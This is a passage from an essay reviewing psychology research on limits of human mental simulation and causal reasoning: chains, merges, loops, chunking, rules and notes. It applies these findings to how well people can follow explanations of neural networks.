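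A plausible explanation for the difference is that someone watching a ball only has to follow it, while someone imagining it also has to work out where it goes next. But even still images compete with each other in the imagination. Researchers writing in Undark describe experiments in which a measure of imagery called priming fell to chance once people had to hold about three or four imagined items in mind. The images were already less precise when people imagined more than one item.

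### Three factors and six steps

All of these experiments used short tasks and unfamiliar material. Klein (1998), in *Sources of Power*, studied experienced people, such as firefighters, who make high-stakes decisions. He and his colleague Beth Crandall reviewed cases in which someone had imagined how a situation came about or how it would develop. Each simulation seemed to depend on only a few causal factors, "rarely more than three", and to pass through about six changes of state. Klein compared this to having to design a machine with only three moving parts.

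Klein asked an expert, Andrzej Bloch, to predict how the Polish economy would do during 1990 as the country moved to a free market. Without prompting, Bloch reduced the problem to inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and considered them mostly one after another. He predicted the course of inflation accurately. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, and the currency fell less, which he attributed to the government softening its reforms.

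Klein's work is much weaker evidence than the experiments. Klein described it as a sideline in an exploratory study. Nobody controlled how complicated the situations were, so most of them may have had only three factors that mattered. Whoever analyses a case also has to decide what counts as one step. For example, Klein's list of the changes in Bloch's simulation has five entries, or six if we split the one that combines rising unemployment with a worsening exchange rate.

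Cases like these also depend on people's accounts of their own thinking, which can be wrong. In another of Klein's cases, a British naval officer correctly identified a blip on his radar as a missile. He said he had noticed it accelerating, but the recording showed no acceleration. Collins, in *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, grants that stories can convey subtle points of expertise but thinks relying on them to identify causes goes too far.

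Experts may consider more than three factors but mention only the three that make a good story. Klein's numbers are still worth knowing because they are small and come from people doing real work in fields they understand.

### Do people simulate at all?

Psychologists disagree about whether people understand the physical world by simulating it. One view, associated with Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, is that the brain has something like a physics engine, the part of a video game that calculates how objects move and collide. On this view, people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a rough simulation of it. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites evidence that people's predictions match those of computer simulations with some random noise in them.

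Critics, among them Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, question how much this account can explain. People may often use a heuristic, a shortcut that gives a good enough answer without simulation. For example, someone could predict that a tower will fall just because it is tall and thin. The same paper cites experiments that suggest people make physical judgments using a learned response to what they see, which is efficient but doesn't adapt well to new cases.

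A good test is one where people have no useful rule to apply. Hegarty describes an experiment in which Schwartz asked people to compare how far a wide glass and a narrow glass, filled with water to the same level, could tilt before the water poured out. People who answered from what they knew did very badly. When they closed their eyes and tilted an empty glass, or even an imaginary one, until the water would have reached the rim, they were almost always right. They clearly weren't using a rule they could put into words. But people have poured a lot of drinks, so a defender of heuristics could say that they had learned the right movement from practice.

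A more recent experiment is harder to explain in that way, because it used objects that nobody has handled. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) describes scenes in which a ball falls past obstacles and may meet a teleporter. A ball that touches the entrance reappears at the exit, but one that touches the exit falls straight through. Swapping the entrance and exit changes the ball's path but barely changes the picture. The 100 participants remembered noticeably different objects from the two versions of a scene, which suggests that they had worked out where the ball would go.

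If people do simulate, their simulations leave a lot out. According to *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021), people who imagine an object moving behind a screen seem to account for its speed but not its acceleration.

People probably both simulate a mechanism and use rules about it, as Schwartz and Black proposed for gears. Someone reading an explanation of a neural network will probably have to simulate it, at least at first.

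However, people may not picture anything when they run a mechanism in their heads. When Schwartz and Black asked people whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another, people took longer the further the gears had to turn, as if they were watching the gears rotate. This pattern did not always hold when people saw a schematic diagram instead of a realistic picture. Explanations of neural networks are nearly always schematic, and their parts, such as a feature for French text, don't rotate, so the findings about spatial memory may not apply to them. The habit of working through the parts in order is more likely to apply, because it comes from having to infer what each part does from the one before it.

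### Why the limits differ

People can relate up to four variables even if they can move only one imagined object at a time, because the variables don't all have to move. In the step of the eight-part machine that relates the lever, the load and the clutch, the lever has already moved and the load stays as it is, so only the clutch has to change.

People can imagine only one part changing at a time, and they can consider at most about four variables together when working out what that change will be. A reader watching the real machine might be able to follow three or four parts moving together, but would learn only what the machine did, not what it would have done if the lever had been left down. Klein's three factors are all the causes in a simulation, however many steps it takes.

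None of these studies measured all the limits in the same people with the same mechanism, so this way of fitting them together is plausible but untested. If it is right, each step of an explanation should change only one part and leave the reader little to remember for later, as well as relating only a few variables. A chain of pulleys comes close to allowing this, but some systems can't be mentally animated piece by piece.

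## Why loops and merging paths are harder than chains

People can follow a chain of pulleys because they can finish one part before starting the next. The same number of parts can be much harder to follow if they connect in loops or merging paths.

The four example systems here each have five parts, A to E, and every part is either on or off. In the chain, each part after A copies the one before it. In the fork, B and D both copy A, then C copies B and E copies D. In the merge, B copies A and D copies C, while E copies B when D is off and does the opposite of B when D is on. In the loop, B to E work as in the chain, but A does the opposite of E.

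Suppose someone knows these rules and works out one part at a time. In the chain, they only have to remember the state of the part they just worked out. In the fork, if they want to know about both C and E, they have to remember two states, because they must return to A after following the first branch. If they only care about E, they can ignore B and C, and the fork becomes a short chain.

In the merge, they have to remember B while they work out D, and then use both together, because either one alone gives no information about E. A mistake about either also reverses the answer, whereas in the fork, someone who gets B wrong can still get E right.

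For the loop, we also need to know how long changes take, so suppose each part responds one step after the part before it. If all five parts are off at the start, A turns on at step 1, B at step 2, and so on until E turns on at step 5. E then turns A off at step 6, and the others turn off in the same order. C is on from step 3 to step 7 and off from step 8 to step 12, so we can't say whether C is on without knowing which step we are at. A person can keep track of this by remembering the latest change and the step number. But if A and D are on at the start and the rest are off, several changes move around the loop at the same time, and the person needs to remember all five states as well as the step number.

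| System | Connections | Most things to remember at once | Most parts that jointly set another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Merge | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Loop | 5 | 2 to 6 | 1 |

The chain, the fork and the merge have the same number of parts and the same number of connections, so we can't use either count to judge which is harder. The table is only a tally, though, and doesn't measure how often people make mistakes.

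### Errors in small causal networks

Psychologists have tested people on chains, forks and merges of three or four variables. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) describes three common errors, drawing on a review by Rottman and Hastie. In the paper's experiment, students learned made-up causal links between variables such as interest rates, trade deficits and retirement savings. They saw 32 cases that showed how strong the links were, then judged how likely one variable was to be in a given state.

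People tend to mistakenly judge the last variable in a chain more likely when the first is present, even when they already know the state of the middle one. In 12 of the 32 chain cases, the first and middle variables were both present, and the last was present in nine of these. In four cases the middle variable was present without the first, and the last was present in three. Both proportions are 75%, so the first variable makes no difference once we know the middle one.

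People also make errors when paths merge, so that two causes share an effect. Suppose a friend has a headache that only alcohol or flu could have caused. Learning that they drank last night makes flu less likely, because the alcohol could explain the headache. With the experiment's figures, the correct probability of flu is 71% given the headache alone, 60% if the friend also drank, and 100% if they didn't. People usually adjust their answers too little, or not at all.

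The third error is giving answers too close to 50%. Rottman and Hastie found that people did this especially when two variables gave conflicting evidence about another variable.

The difficulty of a network depends partly on the question, because a fork can become a kind of merge when we reason backwards. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* used a fork in which each effect had an 80% chance of being present when the cause was. People could ignore one effect when predicting the other from the cause, but they had to combine the two effects to infer the cause. The correct probability that the cause was present was 94% if both effects were present, 80% if they knew only that one was present, and 50% if one was present and the other absent.

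These merges were also easier than the one in the table, because their causes worked independently of each other. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* reports that very little research has examined merges whose causes interact. We therefore know less about these merges than about other types, although they matter most for Premise 2.

### Shortcuts that might explain the errors

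People may look at a network two variables at a time. Fernbach and Sloman proposed that people learn which variables affect which this way, and *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* found errors consistent with that. Of the errors people made about the structure, 82% were links that didn't exist. If one variable affected another only through a third, people usually added a direct link between them. They judged such pairs correctly 16% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

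Someone who makes this mistake could still predict the system's ordinary behaviour, but they would expect the first variable to keep affecting the last after someone removed the middle one. Premise 1 is about this kind of question, where a person has to predict the effect of a change to the system.

Davis and Rehder proposed a different explanation, described in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025). In their account, people imagine some of the states a system could be in, starting with ones that look typical, and base their judgments on those. If every cause makes its effect more likely, the typical states are those in which everything is present or everything is absent. People may stop after about a dozen states, so the starting point can affect their judgments, which it wouldn't if they imagined thousands.

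The 32 chain cases show how this would produce an error. All three variables are present in nine of them. If someone counts those nine twice, the last variable seems to be present in 18 of the 21 cases where the first two are (86%). It is still present in three of the four cases where the middle one is present but the first isn't (75%), so the first variable wrongly appears to matter even when the middle one is known to be present.

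Rehder tested the account on a network in which one variable affects another through two paths. When all four links made their effects more likely, people wrongly treated the two middle variables as related even when they knew the state of their shared cause. When one of the four links made its effect less likely, this error disappeared. The account predicts this because no state of the network fits all four links, so people have no typical state to start from. They may still have misjudged other things about the network, such as how much the first variable affects the last overall.

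Forgetting the network can't be the main cause of the error, because the descriptions of the links stayed on the screen. The sampling account also doesn't fully explain the effects of time pressure. Kolvoort and colleagues gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds to answer. If the account is right, people with less time should imagine fewer states and make all three errors more often. They were less accurate and gave answers closer to 50%, but the other two errors didn't change noticeably. Those two errors weren't associated with low confidence either, so people may not notice when they make them.

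### How people think about loops

People's beliefs about cause and effect often contain loops. Rehder and Martin (2011), in *A Generative Model of Causal Cycles*, cite a study by Kim and Ahn in which people drew how the symptoms of mental disorders affect one another. Of these drawings, 65% contained loops.

Kim and colleagues later suggested that people simplify a loop by unrolling it for one step. If insomnia causes anxiety and anxiety causes insomnia, for example, people would imagine each affecting the other only once. Rehder and Martin built a similar model and tested it on 96 students in two experiments. The students learned about invented categories, such as a type of star with four typical features. Two of the features caused each other, and a third caused the fourth. The students then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various objects were to belong to the category.

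When each cause worked 75% of the time, objects missing one feature got an average rating of 33.9. Objects missing both features of a linked pair averaged 69.4, even though they had fewer typical features. People seemed to care most about whether linked features were present or absent together. The one-step model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings across the two experiments.

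*Reasoning With Causal Cycles* reports four later experiments that count against unrolling. Their results fit better with the idea that people represent the balance a loop settles into. That shortcut is sensible for a toilet cistern, which fills until the float shuts the valve, but it can't work for the five-part loop above, which never settles.

Neither paper shows whether people can follow a loop around several times, since participants only judged which features belong together. In *Causal learning from interventions and dynamics in continuous time* (Bramley, Mayrhofer and Gerstenberg, 2017), people learned how devices worked by intervening on them, and some devices contained loops. Successful learners intervened in ways that kept things simple, and a strategy of building and testing one hypothesis at a time accounted for people's judgments.

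### Counting people in a store

The number of people in a store depends on how many were there a minute ago, so even this is a small loop:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + I_t - O_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of people in the store at the end of minute $t$, $I_t$ is the number who entered during that minute, and $O_t$ is the number who left. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave students the entry and exit figures below. The last row assumes 20 people were in the store at the start.

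| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| In the store | 21 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 21 | 17 | 12 | 8 |

The most people enter in minute 4, and entries exceed exits by the most in minute 2, but the store is fullest at the end of minutes 6 and 7. People can see this without calculating a running total, because the number in the store can't fall until more people leave than enter, which first happens in minute 8.

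In the original version of the task, 173 graduate students, mostly at MIT, saw a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a store each minute for 30 minutes. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most people left. Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for the fullest time was the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a total should rise and fall in the same pattern as the flow into it.

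Students who saw a line graph of the simpler 12-minute version did not do significantly better than those in the original experiment, and a table or written text didn't help either. A bar graph may have helped a little (69% identified the fullest time, compared with 52% for the line graph), but the difference could be chance. People also didn't do significantly better when the problem was about a bathtub or the distance between two cars.

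In another experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave once they had answered every question correctly. Otherwise, they had to stay for up to an hour. On their first attempt, 16% correctly identified the fullest time, compared with 19% of a group without this incentive. The experimenters then told the 32 students which of their answers were wrong. Of the 27 who had got the fullest time wrong, four got it right on their second attempt.

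An even simpler problem suggests why none of this helped much. A store starts empty, and every minute ten people enter and five leave. When 37 undergraduates were asked how many people were in the store at the end of each of the first five minutes, 18 didn't give the correct answer of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and most of those wrote 5 every time. Clearer displays and better incentives help people who know what to calculate but find it laborious, but many of these students didn't know that they had to add each minute's change to the total so far.

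So these failures are poor evidence for a limit on working memory, and Cronin and colleagues reject that explanation. But the failures do show that even people with a lot of mathematical training can misunderstand a system with one total and two flows. Someone explaining a loop therefore can't assume that readers will understand it just because it is small.

### Tracing a program by hand

Tracing a short program by hand is the closest laboratory task to following a computation through a network. When a line uses two earlier values, two paths merge, and people have to remember which value belongs to which name.

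*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) reports four experiments, each with 12 to 15 people who knew the programming language Python. The participants weren't allowed to take notes. After seeing ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, they remembered about seven of the values.

In the second experiment, participants saw a program one line at a time. One line might set x to 3 + 4, and the next might set t to x − 1. They typed the value of each new variable, and then the line disappeared. On average, they got to about line 8 before making a mistake, from which Crichton and colleagues infer that participants could keep track of about six variables.

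Of their 101 mistakes, 53 were answers they would have got by swapping two variables, such as using the value of t where the line had b. The other 48 were calculation errors. The swaps usually came later, at a median of line 7, compared with line 3.5 for the calculation errors. Some of the apparent swaps may have been calculation errors too, though. By line 7 there are more earlier values, so a wrong answer is more likely to match a swap by chance.

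Six or seven is more than the limit of about four found with the bar graphs, but these people were mostly remembering values rather than relating them to each other. The programs also used only addition and subtraction, so none of these merges involved an interaction. Programs with interactions would probably be harder to trace.

In the third experiment, people could look back at any line, but every line was blurred except the one under their mouse. Each program had four lines that set a variable to a number and three that combined two variables. In 45% of trials, people started at the top and worked down. In the rest, they started with the last line and looked up each value when they needed it.

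People who worked backwards had more trouble than those who worked forwards. They returned to each line about 1.4 more times on average, mostly to the lines that combined two variables. One person, for example, read that b was o + s and looked up o, but then had to go back to b before looking up s. They had apparently forgotten s while working out o. When the experimenters rewrote the programs as separate functions, which hid the order of the steps, working forwards no longer had an advantage.

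### Systems with no first step

In these programs, there is always a next line that someone can work out, but some machines have no such order. One example is a frame made of four rods hinged end to end, with one rod fixed to a table. If we turn one of the two rods hinged to the fixed one, the remaining two must move so that their ends still meet. We have to work out the movements of those two rods together.

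Hegarty reports, from work with Kozhevnikov, that success with systems people can't break into steps is especially closely related to spatial ability, because reasoning about these systems relies more on spatial working memory. The strategies that save memory with pulleys don't help with the frame, because people can't finish working out any part until they have worked out all of them. By contrast, once people have a rule for gears, their success is less related to spatial ability and somewhat more related to verbal ability.

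### Merges and loops in a neural network

Paths merge throughout a neural network because each neuron combines many inputs. Even the copying circuit that completes "Ada" with "Byron" has a merge, since its second head uses both the current word and the tags on earlier words.

A neuron's inputs usually interact because of what the neuron does after adding them up, not because of the addition itself. In one common design, a neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one input adds 2 to the sum and another subtracts 3. When the second input is off, switching on the first raises the output from 0 to 2. When the second is on, switching on the first raises the sum from −3 to −1, so the output stays at 0. The effect of the first input therefore depends on the second, and a real neuron may have thousands of inputs.

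The paths also split and merge again in later layers. If there are five layers of ten neurons between an input and an output, and each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, there are 100,000 paths from the input to the output. Some may raise the output while others lower it, as in Rehder's network with two conflicting paths. A person can follow any one of these paths as a chain, but they can't work out what the network does from that path alone.

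A language model usually computes a single word without loops. A loop appears when it writes a longer passage, because each new word becomes part of the input for the next. We can unroll this loop into a series of separate runs, and the words already written stay on the page, so we don't have to remember them. But suppose we want to know how an answer would have ended if a feature had been off when the model computed the third word. If turning it off changes that word, the input to every later run changes too, and we have to work through all of them again.

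## How chunks, rules and notes extend the limit

Many people understand computers, engines and living cells, all of which have thousands of parts or more. This needs explaining if people can relate only about four inputs at a time. A mechanic who correctly predicts from a noise which part will fail looks like a counterexample to Premise 2.

A person can understand a car without exceeding the limit because she never has to consider all its parts together. She has learned to see some groups of parts as single units, and she knows rules that let her predict what a part will do without picturing it. She can make notes or look at a diagram. She can also ignore most of the car at any moment, because the brakes, for example, have little to do with the fuel pump. Each of these methods has a drawback, though, and none works on every system (Premise 3).

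### Chunks in chess

The mechanic's units are chunks, and the best-known evidence for how much chunks can help comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

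When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. This suggests that the master didn't simply have a better memory. He wasn't remembering whole games either. In a further test he recognised four of nine positions but recalled those four hardly any better than the rest (83% of the pieces compared with 79%).

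Chase and Simon attributed masters' recall to seeing familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. In earlier experiments by de Groot, masters had recalled more than 20 pieces. If a player has room for only about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. Chase and Simon suggested that players keep only a label for each chunk in working memory and use it to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. They also timed the players and treated a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk.

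Three players is a tiny sample, but later work mostly supports the findings. *Expert Chess Memory* found that the two-second boundary held up, although its masters used substantially larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. The result for random boards needs a small correction. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* indicates that experts keep some advantage on random material from their own field, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

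Learning chunks like these takes years of practice. The usual estimate is that a chess master knows about 50,000 of them, and they don't transfer well. Masters find even the mirror image of a position harder to recall.

Recalling pieces is also not the same as relating them. There is some reason to think chunks help with both, since de Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players but are much better at picking the right ones to consider. But a chunk saves effort only while its contents don't matter separately. Someone who knows the eight-part machine well might think of the spring and the clutch as a single overload release. That makes the question about the lever easy, because lifting the lever under a heavy load trips the release and the wheel stops. If we then ask what would happen with a broken spring, they have to take the chunk apart again. (The clutch would stay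 engaged, so this time the wheel really would reverse.)

### Chunks made on the spot

People can also group things they have never seen before, such as when they split a new phone number into twos and threes. Soni and Frank built a computer model of the brain areas involved in working memory to study how people learn to do this. According to Brown University, they tested the model on coloured blocks pointing in different directions, and it had to recall which way each one pointed. With practice, it learned to store similar colours together, such as blue and light blue.

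Another version of the model had plenty of space but couldn't form chunks, and it was worse at both storing and retrieving the blocks. Soni thinks this is because holding many items at once makes it too hard to learn how to manage them. This result is about a model, although the model reproduced a 2018 experiment with people.

A chess master can recover every piece from a chunk, but the model's chunks lose some precision about each block, which lets it hold more blocks. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* also describes this trade-off in people. A reader who mentally merges two similar components of an explanation may be making the same trade-off, and won't notice a problem until a question depends on the difference between them.

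If people can make chunks on the spot, perhaps they could put those chunks inside larger ones and hold as much as they liked. Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks (2026), in *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory*, argue that they can't. In their theory, someone who can hold $C$ items without chunking can hold and retrieve at most

$$M = 2^{C-1}$$

items with it. If $C$ is four, the maximum is eight.

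Suppose someone has sorted eight words into four pairs, and the four pairs into two groups. At first they hold only the two groups in mind. To recall the first pair of words, they open the first group, which leaves them holding two pairs and the unopened second group. Then they open the first pair and now hold two words, one pair and one group, which makes four things. Another layer of pairs would double the number of words but also add a fifth thing to hold.

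Zhong and colleagues compared this prediction with old experiments in which people recalled strings of words that ranged from random to ordinary English. The number of words people could recall perfectly rose as the strings became more like English, then levelled off at about eight. However, Zhong and colleagues had to extrapolate these numbers, because people made some mistakes even on the shortest strings. The journal assessed the derivation as solid but the biological basis and the testing as incomplete.

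The chess master's 16 pieces don't contradict the theory, because he had already learned his chunks. Someone reading about an unfamiliar mechanism hasn't learned any chunks for it, so if the theory is right, grouping the components might let them hold eight instead of four, but not fifty.

### A chain of thirty gears

A good rule can help much more than that. Suppose thirty gears stand in a row, each meshing with the next, and the first turns clockwise. Which way does the last one turn?

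Someone who simulates the gears works out that the second turns anticlockwise, the third clockwise, and so on for 29 steps. If they have a 2% chance of getting each step wrong, their chance of getting every step right is $0.98^{29}$, or about 56%. Their chance of giving the right answer is a little higher, because two mistakes cancel out:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.96^{29}\right) \approx 0.65$$

Someone who uses the parity (odd-or-even) rule needs only one step. Thirty is even, so the last gear turns anticlockwise, the opposite way to the first.

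In *Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules* (1996), Schwartz and Black studied how people get from simulation to this rule. They used answer times, hand movements, word choice and errors to tell which method people were using. According to a summary by Davies (2002), people answered faster, talked more about numbers and stopped gesturing as they gained experience with gear problems. Schwartz and Black compare the imagined gears to a source of evidence, because people watch them much as they would watch real gears and notice the pattern.

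People therefore usually need to be able to simulate a small version of a mechanism before they can find a rule for the large one. Three or four gears are enough to show that the directions alternate. But picturing the gears can also get in the way, since people whose hands are restrained are more likely to find the parity rule than people who gesture while they think.

The parity rule gives only the last gear's direction. We need a different rule for its speed (if the first gear has 20 teeth and the last has 40, the last turns at half the speed of the first, whatever gears are in between). We also can't use the parity rule to work out whether a knob on one gear will meet a groove on the next, because that depends on how far each gear has turned.

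More seriously, the rule can give wrong answers when the mechanism changes. If we take out the seventeenth gear and leave a gap, the last of the 29 remaining gears is now odd-numbered, so the rule predicts that it will turn clockwise, but it won't turn at all. Or suppose we add a thirty-first gear and bend the row into a ring, so that the last gear meshes with the first. The rule predicts that both will turn clockwise, which is impossible for meshing gears, so the ring is stuck.

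Anyone who pictures the gap or the ring can see what is wrong. Schwartz and Black found that people go back to simulating when a rule fails, but they have to notice the failure. Premise 1 requires people to predict what happens when a part changes, and a rule is enough for that only if they also know why it holds.

### Writing on the diagram

People can use notes without practice or a clever rule. Someone working through a pulley system can draw an arrow on each pulley after working out which way it turns, so they don't have to remember the direction.

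Hegarty and Steinhoff tested this in 1997 by letting some people write on the diagrams. Hegarty reports that among people with low spatial ability, those who made notes made fewer errors than those who didn't. But only about half of the people allowed to make notes chose to, and they may have been more careful or more motivated, which would make the notes look more useful than they were. Still, the result fits Hegarty's computer model, which also did better when it had less to remember.

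The main drawback of notes is the time it takes to write them and to find the right one later. The people who traced programs backwards similarly had to keep returning to the same lines.

Notes also help people more with remembering results than with relating them to each other. The academics in the bar-graph experiment could look at the graphs throughout, but they still couldn't work out how five variables interacted. With enough paper, they could perhaps have compared the bars two at a time and written down each difference. That works for five variables with two values each, which take 32 bars, but twenty such variables would take more than a million.

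Nobody seems to have measured how far notes extend the limit in general. The forum post *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress* suggests that people can work with about ten chunks if they write things down, but it says the number is made up. It also argues that if an idea has 30 parts that people must consider at once, somebody has to find a way to think of it as having fewer. That seems right, though whether this is possible depends on the idea.

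### Rooms and cubicles

The mechanic can ignore the fuel pump while she works on the brakes because the two hardly affect each other. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) called systems like this nearly decomposable. Their parts form groups, with strong links within each group and weak but not negligible links between groups. Many systems have several levels of such groups. A later commentary by Augier and Simon, quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*, gives the example of an animal divided into organs, tissues and cells.

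Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises Simon's example of heat moving between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. In a simple version, one room contains cubicles A and B, and another contains C and D. Every minute, the warmer cubicle in each room loses a quarter of the temperature difference to the cooler one. Heat also passes between A and C, and between B and D, but a thick wall separates the rooms, so only 1% of the difference gets through.

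| Minute | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 60 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

If we ignored the wall, we would predict temperatures of 25, 15, 12 and 8 after one minute, and all four would be right to within 0.2 degrees. After ten minutes, the cubicles in each room have almost exactly the same temperature, so we can treat each room as one thing. From then on, the temperature gap between the rooms shrinks by 2% a minute. We never have to consider more than two temperatures at a time, even though all four affect one another.

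Suppose the wall is as thin as the partitions, so that a quarter of the difference passes through it too. After one minute, A is at 21 degrees and C is at 16. Someone who ignored the heat passing through the wall would get both temperatures wrong by four degrees, and there would be no point in dividing the building into rooms.

Grouping cuts the number of links more in larger systems. A hundred components have 4,950 possible links between pairs. If they form ten groups of ten, there are 450 possible links inside the groups and 45 between them, and nobody has to think about more than ten components at once. Ten is still too many to relate in one step, but each group might divide further.

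Ignoring a weak link can let small errors grow. After an hour, the first room has cooled to 16.5 degrees, while someone who ignored the wall would still expect it to be at 20. A weak link can also matter a great deal when it affects something that switches on or off. If the first room had a heater that came on below 17 degrees, it would come on after about 46 minutes, and the person who ignored the wall would not know why.

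### When there is nothing to exploit

All four methods depend on structure in the system. Chunks help if the same patterns keep coming back, and a rule like parity works because all the gears behave alike. Notes help if there are intermediate results to write down, which is why they are little use for the frame of four hinged rods. Hierarchy needs weak links. Without any of this structure, people are back to about four interacting inputs.

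Simon's example of a safe shows how much easier a problem becomes when its parts can be solved separately, even if the number of parts stays the same. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, a thief can solve them one at a time, which takes about 500 tries on average. Without the clicks, the thief has to find all ten settings at once, which takes about 50 billion billion tries on average.

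This also weakens the objection about computers, engines and cells. Engineers build computers and engines from modules with few connections between them, and biologists understand some parts of the cell much better than others. Simon warned in *The Architecture of Complexity* that we may be largely unable to understand complex systems without a hierarchy, because analysing them would take more memory or computation than we have. If so, the systems that people understand are a biased sample, and are weak evidence about whether people could understand a system chosen at random.

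Neural networks have some structure of this kind. The copying circuit works for "Ada Byron" and almost any other pair of words, so a reader only has to understand it once. But ordinary training doesn't require the network to keep its parts separate. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the same neurons help represent many unrelated features, so a group of neurons is probably strongly connected to the rest. Dividing the network into features may give more clearly separated groups, and researchers sometimes combine features into supernodes, which give the reader ready-made chunks.

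Where a network has no such structure, or nobody has found it, these methods start to fail in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose ten strong inputs each add 1 to a feature's activation, and 2,000 weak inputs each add 0.01. An explanation that shows only the strong inputs looks reasonable, because each of them adds a hundred times more than any weak input. But the weak inputs together add 20 of the total 30, so the explanation leaves out two-thirds of the activation. If the weak inputs all rise and fall together, one number can represent them. If they vary separately, a short explanation will often be wrong, and a more accurate one will be too long for anyone to simulate.

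## When a longer explanation stops helping

According to Premise 4, lengthening an explanation that is already beyond the limit gives no more insight. To test this, we need to measure insight, and the best measure is what a person can do with the explanation. Someone with insight into the eight-part machine can predict which way the wheel will turn and what would change if the spring broke, and can notice when somebody has assembled the machine wrongly.

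Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable) from its utility (whether it helps people reach a goal, such as making a better decision). An explanation can easily be plausible without being useful, so asking people whether they understand it is quicker than testing whether it helps them, but not a substitute.

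### Feeling sure and being right

People tend to overestimate how deeply they can explain the way things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a term from Rozenblit and Keil. For example, someone may feel sure they know how a zip works until asked what the slider does to the teeth.

Hong and Roth measured something similar with 28 volunteers, who predicted how GPT-4, a language model, would answer yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700.

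Some people even switched from a right answer to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant but didn't determine the model's answer.

Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time. Participants also rated their predictions rather than their understanding, so this isn't quite the illusion of explanatory depth. But anyone who judged these explanations by people's confidence would have thought them far more useful than they were.

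### Longer rules about aliens

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested directly whether size matters by giving people explanations of different lengths. The explanations were rules about what aliens like to eat, so people couldn't use what they already knew about food. Each question gave a few facts about an alien, a set of rules about which foods suit it in which circumstances, and a recommended meal. Participants had to check whether the meal followed from the rules. A second version used medicines instead of meals.

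The researchers recruited 600 people and kept 452, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. In the experiment on length, the rule sets had two, six or ten lines.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, later ran similar experiments with explanations of two, five or ten lines. They recruited 900 people and kept 367. Participants had to check a recommendation, make one themselves, and say whether changing one of the facts would change whether the recommendation suited the alien.

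This table shows how many seconds, on average, each change to the rules added to the time taken to answer correctly. Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
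| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each fact | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the earlier study, but only 8 or 9 in the later one. Length had much less effect on accuracy. In the earlier study, people tended to make slightly more mistakes with longer rules. In the later one, none of the changes in the table had a significant effect on accuracy.

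Accuracy held up, which seems to count against Premise 4, but the study's design might explain this. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder questions would mostly have made people slower rather than less accurate. They had also removed the people who were most likely to make mistakes. The rules stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

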